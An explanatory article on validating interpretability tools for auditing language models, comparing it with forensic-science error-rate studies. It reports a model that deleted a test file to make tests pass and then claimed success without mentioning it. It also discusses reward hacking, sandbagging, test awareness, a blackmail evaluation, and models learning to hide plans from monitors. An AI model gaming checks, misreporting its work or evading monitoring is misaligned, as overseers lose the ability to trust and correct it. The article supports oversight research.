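# Validating learned interpretability tools when ground truth is scarce

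## What learned interpretability tools are and why their errors are hard to count

Learned interpretability tools are machine-learning models that researchers train to make statements about the inside of another model, called the target model. In most current work, the target is a large language model, which takes in text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token. It processes the text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which the next layer turns into a new list. Each of these lists is called an activation. Activations contain much of what the model has computed about the text so far, including some information that never appears in its reply, but people cannot read this information directly from the numbers.

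A tool that turned activations into plain statements would help anyone who has to check whether a model is safe. But the tool is itself trained and makes mistakes, and auditors seldom have another way to learn what they use it to find out, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested. They usually lack ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the tool, which they would need to tell wrong readings from right ones and count the errors.

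### Four kinds of tool

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes an activation and scores it for one property the researcher chose beforehand, such as whether a statement is true. To build a probe, the researcher collects activations from texts with and without the property, labels them, and trains the classifier to match the labels. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines a probe as a freshly fitted linear decoder, which means the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire built probes to catch models gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task.

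A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set learned in training. Training rewards sums that are close to the original activation and use few features. The SAE outputs a list of features and their strengths but doesn't name the features, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and decide what it stands for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this step is sometimes difficult and that the set of features can have gaps that are hard to predict.

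An activation oracle is a language model that takes in activations and a question in ordinary English, and answers in English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) write a prompt containing the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and the question, then add the target model's activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders. They trained the oracle on about a million examples whose answers were available in the text the activations came from: questions about a chatbot's standing instructions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and requests to predict neighbouring words. Training rewards the oracle for matching the reference answer. One of their tests used models that researchers had trained to play the game Taboo by giving hints for a secret word without using it. In their illustration, the oracle receives activations from one of these models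 and a question about the secret word, and correctly answers "tree".

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes an activation as input, without a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, train two language models as a pair. The verbalizer turns the activation into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and ran the verbalizer on an activation from the end of the line. Part of the output read "likely completing a joke or rhyme about a rabbit", and the model then ended its next line with "rabbit". The same output also referred to a header, "Foolish poetry!", that does not appear in the prompt.

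### What auditors use them for

Developers already rely on readings like these to examine models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes NLAs as commonly used in pre-deployment audits and cites work on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its safety tests of the model, draws on verbalizer output, SAE features and probes.

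One episode in that card shows why the error rates matter. The model was told to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test and then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model wrote nothing about grading, but the verbalizer's output just after the deletion included "grading will check this", and on roughly a tenth of the tokens the output described the model reasoning about a grader. The SAE showed a feature related to knowing rule-breaking but none for graders. The auditors were inclined to trust the verbalizer, and they suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature. They may well be right, but their stated reason is the number of tokens on which the signal appeared, and a tool with a systematic fault would also produce the same signal repeatedly.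 The model had also been told that most of its reward depended on making the tests pass, so the word "grading" could have come from those instructions.

The tools are still useful because people can read verbalizer texts and oracle answers without specialist training, and other language models can search and summarise thousands of them. NLAs can also suggest explanations that nobody had thought to test. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA over one such conversation and found that it described the user as a native Russian speaker long before the reply began. This led them to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. They doubt that anyone would have thought to ask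 an oracle the right question. They also argue that an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than a yes to a direct question, because the question already contains a plausible guess.

The tools also do well in comparisons with other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated auditing agent investigate a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden property. With an NLA, the agent could find the root of the problem without seeing the training data. An SAE did not reliably help. On Taboo, Karvonen and colleagues report 21% accuracy for their oracle and 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, so the oracle was still wrong about four times in five.

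### Why a good training score is not an error rate

Every tool comes out of training with a score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains why a high score for an NLA does not show that its outputs are true. The score measures whether the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, and a text can do that while describing the activation wrongly. Similarly, if a school class calls its tallest boy Tiny, the name identifies him even though it misdescribes him.

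*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations from a closely related tool, which Chalnev developed independently, identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle from activation to text and back was working, not that the descriptions were good. Plain linear probes were better classifiers on the same activations.

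The extreme case is a degenerate solution, which scores well on the training objective without doing what the tool is meant to do. Bazzani and Mossing give the example of a verbalizer that repeats the passage that produced the activation word for word. The reconstructor starts out as a copy of the target model's early layers, so it could compute nearly the same activation from the original passage. The score would be excellent, but the auditor would learn nothing because they already had the passage.

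The other tools have similar problems. An SAE's score measures the sum of its features, not whether the names people later gave those features fit. A probe's accuracy is established only for the texts its maker labelled. Anthropic built its emotion probes from synthetic stories in which characters feel a given emotion. According to the system card, the probes respond to the emotions of any character in the conversation, including the user, so a high "desperation" score may not reflect the model's own state. The reference answers for oracles mostly come from the text, so an oracle that recovers the gist of the text and reasons from it would score as well as one that reads the target model's own conclusions.

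### Three kinds of claim

How far we can check a tool's output depends on the kind of claim it contains. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. Suppose a tool applied to an activation from this test produces three statements: the text mentions an affair, the activation encodes that the scenario is artificial, and the model believes it is being tested.

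The statement about the affair is a claim about the input text, so anyone can check it by reading that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues automated such checks by having a second language model extract the factual claims from each explanation and compare them with the passage. They found false claims at a substantial rate. Broad statements of theme were correct more often than names and quotations.

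The claim that the activation encodes artificiality is about what information the activation carries. Researchers can check such a claim when they put the information there themselves. Bazzani and Mossing, for instance, added vectors for 58 known concepts to the target's activations and looked for the concepts in the verbalizer's output. With an ordinary activation, researchers have no such record of what it encodes, and the tool may add information of its own. Anthropic's summary of the activation oracle research describes a hypothetical target model that represents several facts about a user without combining them. An oracle trained to predict where people come from might combine them itself and answer that the user is Irish. That could be true even if the activation doesn't encode it. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo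 and colleagues, 2025) raises the more general concern that the descriptions may convey information about the target's input but none about its inner workings.

Claims about what the model believes or intends are the hardest to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the model's underlying beliefs unobservable and do not claim to have checked their readings against them. Instead, they changed the conditions, for instance by making a test more realistic, and found that the readings moved in the expected direction. This is evidence that the tool picks up something related to the belief, but it does not give the proportion of individual readings that are wrong. They also say that a reading of 20% does not mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

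Some claims about a model's motives have consequences that researchers can observe, which makes those claims partly checkable. Bazzani and Mossing showed a model 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct option, followed by one with the mark beside a wrong option. If the model chose wrongly, they removed the misleading mark and ran the question again to see whether the answer changed. This established whether the mark had swayed the model. An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uses similar questions and marks, but it checks whether the explanation correctly reports that the marks are on right or wrong options. Because that is a fact about the text, a good result would be little evidence that the tool can identify why the model answered as it did.

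Auditors care most about a model's beliefs and intentions, since they can already read its text. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions an overseer would like to ask a model, including whether it has an objective it would not admit to and when it sandbags (deliberately underperforms). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that investigations of misconduct by AI systems often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. He adds that models' written reasoning may become a poorer guide as they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Demand is therefore growing for claims about beliefs and intentions, where ground truth is scarcest.

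### Ways of being wrong

Learned interpretability tools can make the same two basic errors as any diagnostic test. A false positive reports a property that the case lacks, and a false negative misses one that it has. Telling these errors from correct results requires a precise statement of the property. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their measure of test awareness to 50 transcripts of real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Both flags are correct if the property is "the model has evaluations in mind", but they are probably false positives if it is "the model believes that it is being evaluated".

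The blackmail test produced false negatives that were unusually easy to spot. In some runs the model wrote openly that it suspected a test, which is close to ground truth, but the NLA measure flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the model's words did. The explanations did not mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where the model wrote it.

Tools that produce free text can also get the subject right but invent details. The NLA's explanation of a passage on Korean historical records included a specific source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage does not mention. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, cite invented and incomplete descriptions as a reason both oracles and NLAs are hard to trust in practice. One explanation can mix true and false statements, as the couplet example did, so an error count needs a stated unit, either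 the single claim or the whole text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* judges each claim separately.

Another error is a confident answer where "cannot tell" would have been right. If an activation contains a person's name but nothing about their tastes, an oracle asked for that person's favourite food will probably name one anyway. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles, which were not trained to express uncertainty, frequently answer even when confidence is low. Scoring that allows only yes or no answers hides this error, because a guess is right about half the time on a balanced set of questions.

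Of all these mistakes, an audit ordinarily reveals only false statements about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't use the frequency of these statements to estimate how often the other mistakes occur, and they limit their findings on confabulation to claims about the input. Claims about beliefs could be wrong more often, since nothing in the text constrains them, or less often, since they tend to be broad and broad claims were wrong less often. Counting false statements about the text can't determine which is the case.

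### The whole pipeline is what needs testing

An auditor always uses a verbalizer or an oracle as part of a larger procedure. Someone picks the layer, chooses the tokens, and words the question if the tool takes one. Often another language model, the judge, sorts the outputs into categories. A person or an automated agent then reads the result and draws a conclusion. A change at any of these steps can change the conclusion.

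The model organism that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated had a hidden habit of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored it during training. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model included this general theme. Those from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not, although they often included particular habits that followed from it. The choice of tokens matters as much. In the Taboo models, Bazzani and Mossing found that the verbalizer's output contained the secret word far more often for tokens at the start of the model's turn than for tokens anywhere else. Simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores of oracles trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues by up to ten percentage points in either direction.

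The way single outputs are combined into a verdict can matter more than any of these. To decide whether a transcript showed test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from the response, obtained an explanation for each, passed every explanation to a judge model, and flagged the transcript if the judge found awareness in even one. They checked the judge by hand on 186 explanations and agreed with it 97% of the time, but under this rule it has 50 chances to wrongly flag each transcript. If it wrongly flagged one clean explanation in a hundred, and its mistakes were independent, a clean transcript would have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, chance of being flagged. Two flags among the 50 Claude Code transcripts suggest that the true rate per explanation was far lower. Still, an auditor needs the error rate per transcript, which neither the 97% nor any figure for the NLA alone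 would have given.

Errors also depend on how people read the tool's explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. An auditor who follows that advice and one who takes each sentence literally will make different mistakes with the same tool on the same transcript. So an error rate describes one combination of tool, settings, judge and reader. A black-box study runs a method on cases with known answers and records how often it is right, without looking at how it gets there. Such a study can treat the whole combination as a single instrument.

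## How forensic science came to test methods whose mistakes stay hidden

Black-box studies matter most where nobody checks a method's answers afterwards. Forensic scientists learned this only after courts had relied for decades on methods whose accuracy nobody had measured. In many of these methods, an examiner compares features of a hair, fingerprint or bullet from a crime scene with those of a sample linked to a suspect, and judges whether the two have the same source. The examiner doesn't know the true answer and seldom finds out later, much like an auditor reading a verbalizer's explanation.

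In the 1990s, DNA analysis gave laboratories a far more accurate way to answer the same question, sometimes from the same piece of evidence. By 2016 it had cleared 342 convicted people in the United States, according to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Roughly half of those cases had involved expert testimony that used untested methods or claimed an accuracy no study supported.

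### Hair, fingerprints and bullet lead

Hair examiners compared two hairs under a microscope and judged whether they could tell them apart. Houck and Budowle (2002), in *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs*, reviewed hairs the FBI Laboratory received between 1996 and 2000. In 80 of 170 examinations, the examiner had found a match. Mitochondrial DNA showed that in nine of those 80, or 11%, the hairs came from different people. The true figure could be higher, because maternal relatives usually share mitochondrial DNA, so a DNA match doesn't prove that two hairs came from the same person.

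Houck and Budowle wrote that DNA had excluded "only nine" of the matches, and they took their results as support for using the two techniques together. PCAST drew a much more negative conclusion from the same nine. The Justice Department was still defending hair comparison with a 1974 study in which an examiner had failed to distinguish nine of some 370,000 pairs of hairs from different people, or about one in 40,000. The first rate is a share of declared matches and the second is a share of pairs from different people, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the 1974 rate offered little reassurance, because the examiner knew that every pair came from two people and could have kept looking until he found a difference.

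A method that never declares a match will have no false positives, so PCAST insists on measuring the false positive rate and the sensitivity together. A 1990 Canadian study with a similar design tested two examiners on hairs from the same person as well as hairs from different people. They made no false matches, but both examiners recognised only two of the 15 same-person pairs.

Some of the nine wrong matches may have involved no mistake by the examiner, because two people's hairs can look alike by chance. The Justice Department called such a match a limitation of the science rather than an error. PCAST rejected the distinction because the jury draws the same wrong conclusion either way. The same reasoning applies to learned tools, so a verbalizer's false explanation counts as an error even when the verbalizer did exactly what its training rewarded.

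Fingerprints had a stronger reputation than hair. After the 2004 bombing of commuter trains in Madrid, investigators found a print on a bag of detonators (Los Angeles Times, *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work*, 2006). An FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that it belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Spanish authorities could not confirm the match, but the FBI detained him anyway. Spanish police then traced the print to another man, Daoud. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the FBI examined Daoud's prints, withdrew its identification and apologised to Mayfield, who had spent 14 days in custody.

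An international committee set up by the FBI attributed the mistake mainly to confirmation bias. The first examiner marked seven points on the crime-scene print before comparing it with Mayfield's. After seeing Mayfield's print, he reinterpreted five of them to fit it better. A second examiner, who knew the first's conclusion, agreed with him. An auditor who suspects that a model has detected it is being tested could similarly read a vague explanation as support for that suspicion.

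Bullet lead analysis failed for a different reason: examiners inferred too much from reliable measurements. From the 1960s until 2005, the FBI compared the chemical composition of crime-scene bullets with that of cartridges in a suspect's possession. Examiners took three samples from each bullet and measured seven elements, including arsenic, antimony and silver, as the National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) describes. They then inferred that bullets with the same composition came from the same box. That would follow only if each batch of molten lead were uniform and unlike every other batch, and if manufacturers and shippers never mixed bullets from different batches. According to PCAST, a single batch could yield anywhere from 12,000 to more than 35 million bullets. Nobody could rule out another batch with the same composition either, so an examiner could say at most that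 two bullets might share a source.

The FBI stopped using the technique in 2005 but still defended its scientific foundation. That defence was fair only for the chemistry. Similarly, an interpretability tool might correctly show that an activation encodes that a scenario is artificial, and the auditor might still be wrong to conclude that the model believes it is being tested.

### Why casework cannot reveal the error rate

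All three methods had long records in real cases, and practitioners treated those records as evidence of accuracy. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the bureau had "an error rate of one per every 11 million cases". He had divided the one known mistake in 11 years by the 11 million identifications the bureau made in that time. PCAST points out that this assumes every mistake was discovered.

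The number of known mistakes depends on how many mistakes examiners make and how many of them are discovered. If the FBI had been wrong once in every thousand identifications, it would have made 11,000 mistakes and could still have recorded only one. The Madrid error was discovered because a second police force worked on the same print and found the right man, a kind of check that few cases get.

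Experience doesn't solve the problem, because examiners can't learn from mistakes that nobody tells them about. An examiner may even see a guilty verdict as confirmation when their own testimony helped produce it. One test of bitemark examiners, published in 2001, took three of its four marks from criminal cases and assumed that the convicted defendants had made them. If bitemark testimony had led to any of those convictions, the answer key relied on the method being tested.

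For a long time, the Justice Department also explained away the errors that did surface. A 1984 FBI manual called fingerprinting "infallible", and examiners commonly testified that the method always gave the right answer when applied correctly. By this reasoning, every mistake was the examiner's and the method's error rate was zero, so no test could count against the method.

Expert witnesses went beyond their evidence in other fields too. When the Justice Department and the FBI reviewed old testimony on hair, they found scientifically invalid statements in more than 95% of the cases where an examiner's testimony had helped incriminate a defendant. Of the 28 examiners in the first 328 cases, 26 had made such statements, so the fault can't lie with a few careless individuals.

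### What the two reviews asked for

Congress had by then ordered a general review of forensic science. The National Research Council of the US national academies published it in 2009 as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. The council found that courts were admitting much forensic evidence "without any meaningful scientific validation, determination of error rates, or reliability testing". It called the problems systemic and listed causes including fragmented laboratories, uneven training and a shortage of published research. Many disciplines that compare features had no system for determining error rates and no studies of how common the features were.

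In 2015, President Obama asked what more scientists could do. PCAST responded by setting explicit criteria for deciding whether a method works and applying them to six methods, including fingerprint, firearm and bitemark comparison. It treated feature comparison as a form of measurement and set three requirements. A method is repeatable if the same examiner reaches the same result on the same material, reproducible if different examiners do, and accurate if examiners give correct answers both when the samples share a source and when they don't. A method doesn't have to be perfect on any of the three, but studies must establish the probability of each.

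A method has foundational validity when studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Validity as applied concerns the method's use in a particular case. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can use the method reliably, and must have done so in this case. Other scientists can check this last point only if they can see the procedures, results and notes. The examiner must also report the method's error rates, show that the samples used to measure them resembled the evidence in the case, and claim no more than the studies support. For example, if a method gives a false positive once in 50 comparisons, the examiner must not imply a lower rate.

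In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges assessing scientific evidence to consider whether the technique can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it.

How researchers test a forensic method depends on how much judgment it involves. PCAST calls a method objective if its steps are precise enough for an automated system, or a person using little or no judgment, to carry out. Researchers can test each of those steps separately, as they have done for DNA from a single person. Fingerprint comparison is subjective because examiners choose which features to look at, decide how much weight to give each, and have their own thresholds for calling a match. These steps take place in the examiner's head,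 so researchers can't test them one at a time. They can only give many examiners many problems with known answers and count the mistakes.

### Six criteria for a validation study

PCAST lists six conditions that such a study must meet.

1. It must use enough examiners and enough samples with known sources, and the samples must be representative of real cases in quality and origin. Tests on clean, complete fingerprints say little about smudged partial ones.
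2. Neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with may have any information about the correct answers.
3. The researchers must fix the design and the analysis in advance and not change them after seeing the results. The Miami-Dade police ran a fingerprint study that found 42 false positives among 995 conclusive answers, or 4.2%. Its authors thought that 35 of the 42 might be clerical slips. Leaving those out would have cut the rate to 0.7%, but PCAST kept them in, partly because the authors could not be sure.
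4. People or organisations with no stake in the outcome must conduct or oversee the study. In drug trials, for example, a company pays for the trial but independent doctors run it.
5. Other scientists must have access to the data, the software and the results.
6. Separate groups must carry out several studies and reach similar conclusions. Firearm comparison fell short here because PCAST could find only one suitable study.

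The third condition guards against honest errors in running a test as well as dishonesty. In a 1978 study of hair comparison, three trainees each looked for matches to one hair among hairs from 100 people. Two picked only the right hair, while the third picked four. His seniors then discussed his choices with him and had him look again until fewer mistakes remained, and a Justice Department document later listed one error for him instead of three. The researcher described all this openly. He seems to have thought the aim was to reach the right answer, but the exercise was meant to measure how often trainees make mistakes.

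### The FBI's fingerprint study

After the Madrid misidentification, an FBI committee recommended testing how well fingerprint examiners perform. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the resulting study, which PCAST called an excellent example of a black-box study. The researchers collected prints from known fingers under controlled conditions, so they had ground truth for every comparison. They assembled 744 pairs, each with one print of the kind found at crime scenes and one of the kind police take from a suspect. The two prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in the other 224. To make the different-finger pairs hard to judge, the researchers searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for similar-looking prints.

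Each of 169 practising examiners received about 100 pairs of prints. The software first showed only the crime-scene print, and the examiner decided whether it was good enough to use. If it was, the examiner saw the second print and decided whether the two had the same source or different sources, or whether the comparison was inconclusive. Examiners could not go back to an earlier pair.

The examiners made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.1%. They erred much more often in the other direction, wrongly excluding a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger. Ulery and colleagues attribute some of this gap to a professional culture in which examiners regard a false match as the worse mistake.

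The study also showed that examiners knew little about their own errors. Of the 169 examiners, 85% made at least one false negative, yet 65% of participants said they were not aware of ever having wrongly excluded a print since their training. Awareness of past mistakes didn't correlate with how many false negatives they made in the test. This is strong evidence that practitioners can't estimate a method's error rate from experience.

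No two examiners made the same false positive, so a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six. But examiners differed widely in how often they reached a conclusion. Their rates for same-finger pairs ranged from 15% to 64%, although part of that spread is chance, because each examiner saw only about 70 such pairs. About seven months later, 75 of the examiners redid some of their comparisons. They repeated 85 to 90% of their conclusive answers, according to PCAST, and about 30% of their wrong exclusions.

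Ulery and colleagues caution that most participants were volunteers, that all of them knew they were being tested, and that the study covered one stage of the work without the checks that normally follow. Blind testing within ordinary casework would avoid the problem of participants knowing about the test. The study also fits PCAST's fourth criterion awkwardly, since two of its four authors worked for the FBI, which had a stake in the result.

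The Miami-Dade study gives another reason for caution, because its false positive rate of 4.2% is about 25 times the 0.17% that PCAST calculates from the FBI data when it leaves out inconclusive answers. The Miami-Dade test should have been easier, since the researchers had not searched a large database for similar-looking prints. PCAST still accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid, and it recommended that juries hear both results with the upper confidence bound for each. Fingerprint comparison evidently had no single error rate, so a witness quoting one would need to say who had been tested and on what.

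### What prosecutors and practitioners objected

The Justice Department rejected PCAST's recommendations. Kaminar, writing in a journal for prosecutors, lists the main complaints. The FBI called PCAST's criteria "subjectively derived" and said PCAST had ignored numerous published studies that met them. The federal firearms bureau complained that PCAST had failed to address studies the bureau submitted, and the association of crime laboratory directors criticized the report's methodology.

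On the day PCAST's report came out, the Justice Department accused it of overlooking studies. PCAST then asked for any such studies and described the response in an addendum (PCAST, 2017). Twenty-six organisations and individuals replied, citing more than 400 papers. PCAST had already read most of them, and none changed its findings. Three months after the report came out, the Justice Department said it had no further studies to offer.

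The complaint about subjective criteria has more merit. No statistical rule makes two good studies enough and one too few, and *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, a 2025 article, treats validity as a matter of degree instead of a pass or a fail. But this argument concerns how much testing a method needs, and it doesn't support a method that has had none. The same article separates research on lifting prints, image quality and statistical models from research on whether examiners decide correctly. A discipline can have a large scientific literature and still lack research on whether its examiners are right.

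Many practitioners argued that validity could rest on other evidence, such as studies showing that no two fingerprints or shoes are exactly alike, examiners' long experience, and certification, training and codes of practice. PCAST replied that all of these are valuable but none gives an error rate. Two shoes may well differ under close enough inspection, but a court needs to know whether an examiner can tell their prints apart. The leading textbook on footwear allows an identification from a single mark if an experienced examiner thinks the mark would not occur on another shoe. PCAST observed that this makes the identification depend on how certain the examiner feels.

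One group of fingerprint specialists compared their work to medicine, where doctors often act on experience without firm evidence. PCAST answered that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that their decisions don't have to meet the legal standard for expert testimony.

The same group also objected, more convincingly, that if only black-box studies counted, they might use up money that could go towards understanding how examiners work and replacing their judgment with objective methods. PCAST agreed for methods whose accuracy good studies had already measured, such as fingerprint analysis. For an untested method, it offered the choice to test it or to stop testifying based on it and develop an objective one.

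Change has been slow. Researchers have since run larger tests, including one with 173 participants, reported in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*. But *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, published in a journal for judges after both reviews, still warns that most forensic methods US courts have admitted have not been tested well enough to estimate their accuracy reliably.

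### How far the comparison with learned tools holds

Learned interpretability tools share the features that made forensic methods hard to assess. Nobody can follow a verbalizer's reasoning from activation to text, auditors rarely learn whether a reading was right, and the people who publish evidence for a tool often built it. Anthropic, for example, trains NLAs, uses them in its audits and develops the models it audits. Its researchers report the tools' failures in detail, but candour alone does not meet PCAST's fourth criterion, which includes independence. A developer who said that a tool had been used in a hundred audits with only one known mistake would be repeating the argument about the 11 million fingerprints, which also counted only known mistakes.

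These tools need black-box studies just as human examiners do, even though their full automation might seem to place them among PCAST's objective methods. Testing each step separately works for DNA because scientists know what each step should produce, but nobody knows what a verbalizer's tenth layer should output. PCAST also demanded tests of software that interprets mixed DNA samples, although the software's developers could write down the mathematics in full. There is less reason to exempt a tool whose rules come from training.

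In some ways, tools are much easier to test than people. The FBI study needed 169 examiners and several weeks to collect about 17,000 decisions. Researchers can run a tool on thousands of cases without fatigue or awareness of being tested affecting the results. They can also rerun a case with one detail changed, and they can inspect and alter the tool's internal workings, which nobody can do with an examiner.

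But running one tool thousands of times is still like testing one examiner. Fingerprint examiners tend to make different mistakes, so a second opinion is useful. A copy of a verbalizer has all the faults of the original, and at fixed settings it will repeat the same false statement every time, so its perfect repeatability is not evidence of accuracy. To learn what PCAST wanted to learn from using many examiners, researchers would have to train several versions of the tool separately and have different auditors read the outputs.

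Results also go out of date sooner for an interpretability tool than for fingerprint examination. Fingerprints do not change from year to year, and examiners change slowly, so a 2011 study could still inform a court in 2016. A verbalizer reads one target model, usually at one layer, and developers replace their models every few months, so the old error rates may not apply to the new version.

A burglar can hide his fingerprints by wearing gloves, but the ridges on his fingers do not adapt to what examiners are good at spotting. Training can make a target model adapt in this way. If developers reward a model for behaviour that a monitoring tool does not flag, the model may come to represent forbidden plans in a form the tool misses. Tests on models that conceal nothing could then greatly overestimate the tool's sensitivity on the models that worry auditors most.

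How much this matters depends on how the auditor uses a reading. PCAST applied its standard to evidence in court and accepted that detectives may follow leads from less established methods. An NLA's mention of Russian served as a lead when it prompted researchers to look for faulty training data, and they could check it by finding the data. A reading that helps a company decide to release a model is closer to evidence in court, especially if nobody can check it by other means.

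The hardest part of forensic validation to carry over to interpretability is getting test cases with known answers. Whether two prints come from the same finger is a physical fact, and researchers can create test cases by asking a volunteer to touch a glass. They can't create test cases for a model's beliefs this way, and no technique yet provides an independent check on claims about beliefs, as DNA testing did for hair comparisons. Model organisms, which are models trained to have a specific hidden property, can fill part of the gap, but researchers have to show that the model really acquired the property and that the property resembles what an auditor would find in an ordinary model.

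## Checking that the tool reads the activations and not the text

Test cases with known answers take a lot of work to build, so it makes sense to rule out hopeless tools first with a few quick controls. Each control repeats the test with one ingredient removed or scrambled, such as the activations, the target model's training or part of the tool itself. If the score hardly changes, the tool didn't need that ingredient to score well, and an error rate from the same test would mean little. If the score drops sharply, the tool is worth studying properly, but we still don't know how often it is right.

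### Control tasks for probes

These controls began with probes. If a probe labels the part of speech of each word in a text with 95% accuracy, the target's activations may encode parts of speech. Or they may encode only which word is present, and the probe may have learned from its own training examples that "table" is usually a noun.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to tell whether a probe reads a property from the activations or has memorised a label for each word. In a control task, every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so "table" might always count as a verb. The target model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well has presumably memorised them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores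 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only five points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats high selectivity as evidence that the activations encode the property, and says that low selectivity doesn't settle whether they do. In part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found linear probes more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

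A control can test for a shortcut only if it preserves that shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a patch, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, will succeed. Patches that use activations from early in the model's written reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early an activation comes. The researchers therefore shuffled the true labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the result, so that these probes could exploit position but nothing else.

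All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by about 0.27 on average. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. If an activation identifies the word, any fixed assignment of labels to words becomes easier to learn. High selectivity also doesn't show that the target model uses the information the probe finds.

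### Withholding the activations

For tools that answer in words, the most important control is a comparison with a model that has no access to the activations. The researcher gives an ordinary language model the same question and the text the target model read, then compares its answers with the tool's. If the ordinary model scores as well, the tool's score is not evidence that it found anything in the activations beyond what was in the text.

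Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this control on two forerunners of today's verbalizers and oracles. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model that has had no special training and lets the model complete a prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. The six tasks came from earlier evaluations and included naming a country's currency, an athlete's sport and a star's constellation. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, LIT averaged 0.64 and Patchscopes 0.38. The same Llama model, given only the text and the question, also averaged 0.64. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model averaged 0.68 and LIT 0.61.

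LIT never saw the text, so it must have recovered at least the name of the country from the activations, but it could then have supplied the currency from its own knowledge. To test whether recovered text and a model's own knowledge would be enough to answer the questions, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then put the questions to an ordinary model that saw only the reconstruction. The ordinary model also averaged about 0.64.

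A better test needs facts that the target has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. The researchers invented people with home countries, favourite foods and favourite sports, and trained the target on their biographies. In one version, the attributes matched stereotypes associated with each person's name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, but the text-only model did so 36% of the time even though it had not been trained on the biographies. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, LIT fell to 3%. When they invented the attributes as well, LIT, Patchscopes and the text-only model all scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the answers.

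Those zeros may have occurred because the activations the tool received didn't encode a person's favourite food. The reverse experiment is stronger evidence against the tool. The researchers trained the verbalizer, but not the target, on the made-up facts, so a faithful tool should have scored zero. LIT gave the made-up answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. An auditor would have wrongly concluded that the target had learned those facts.

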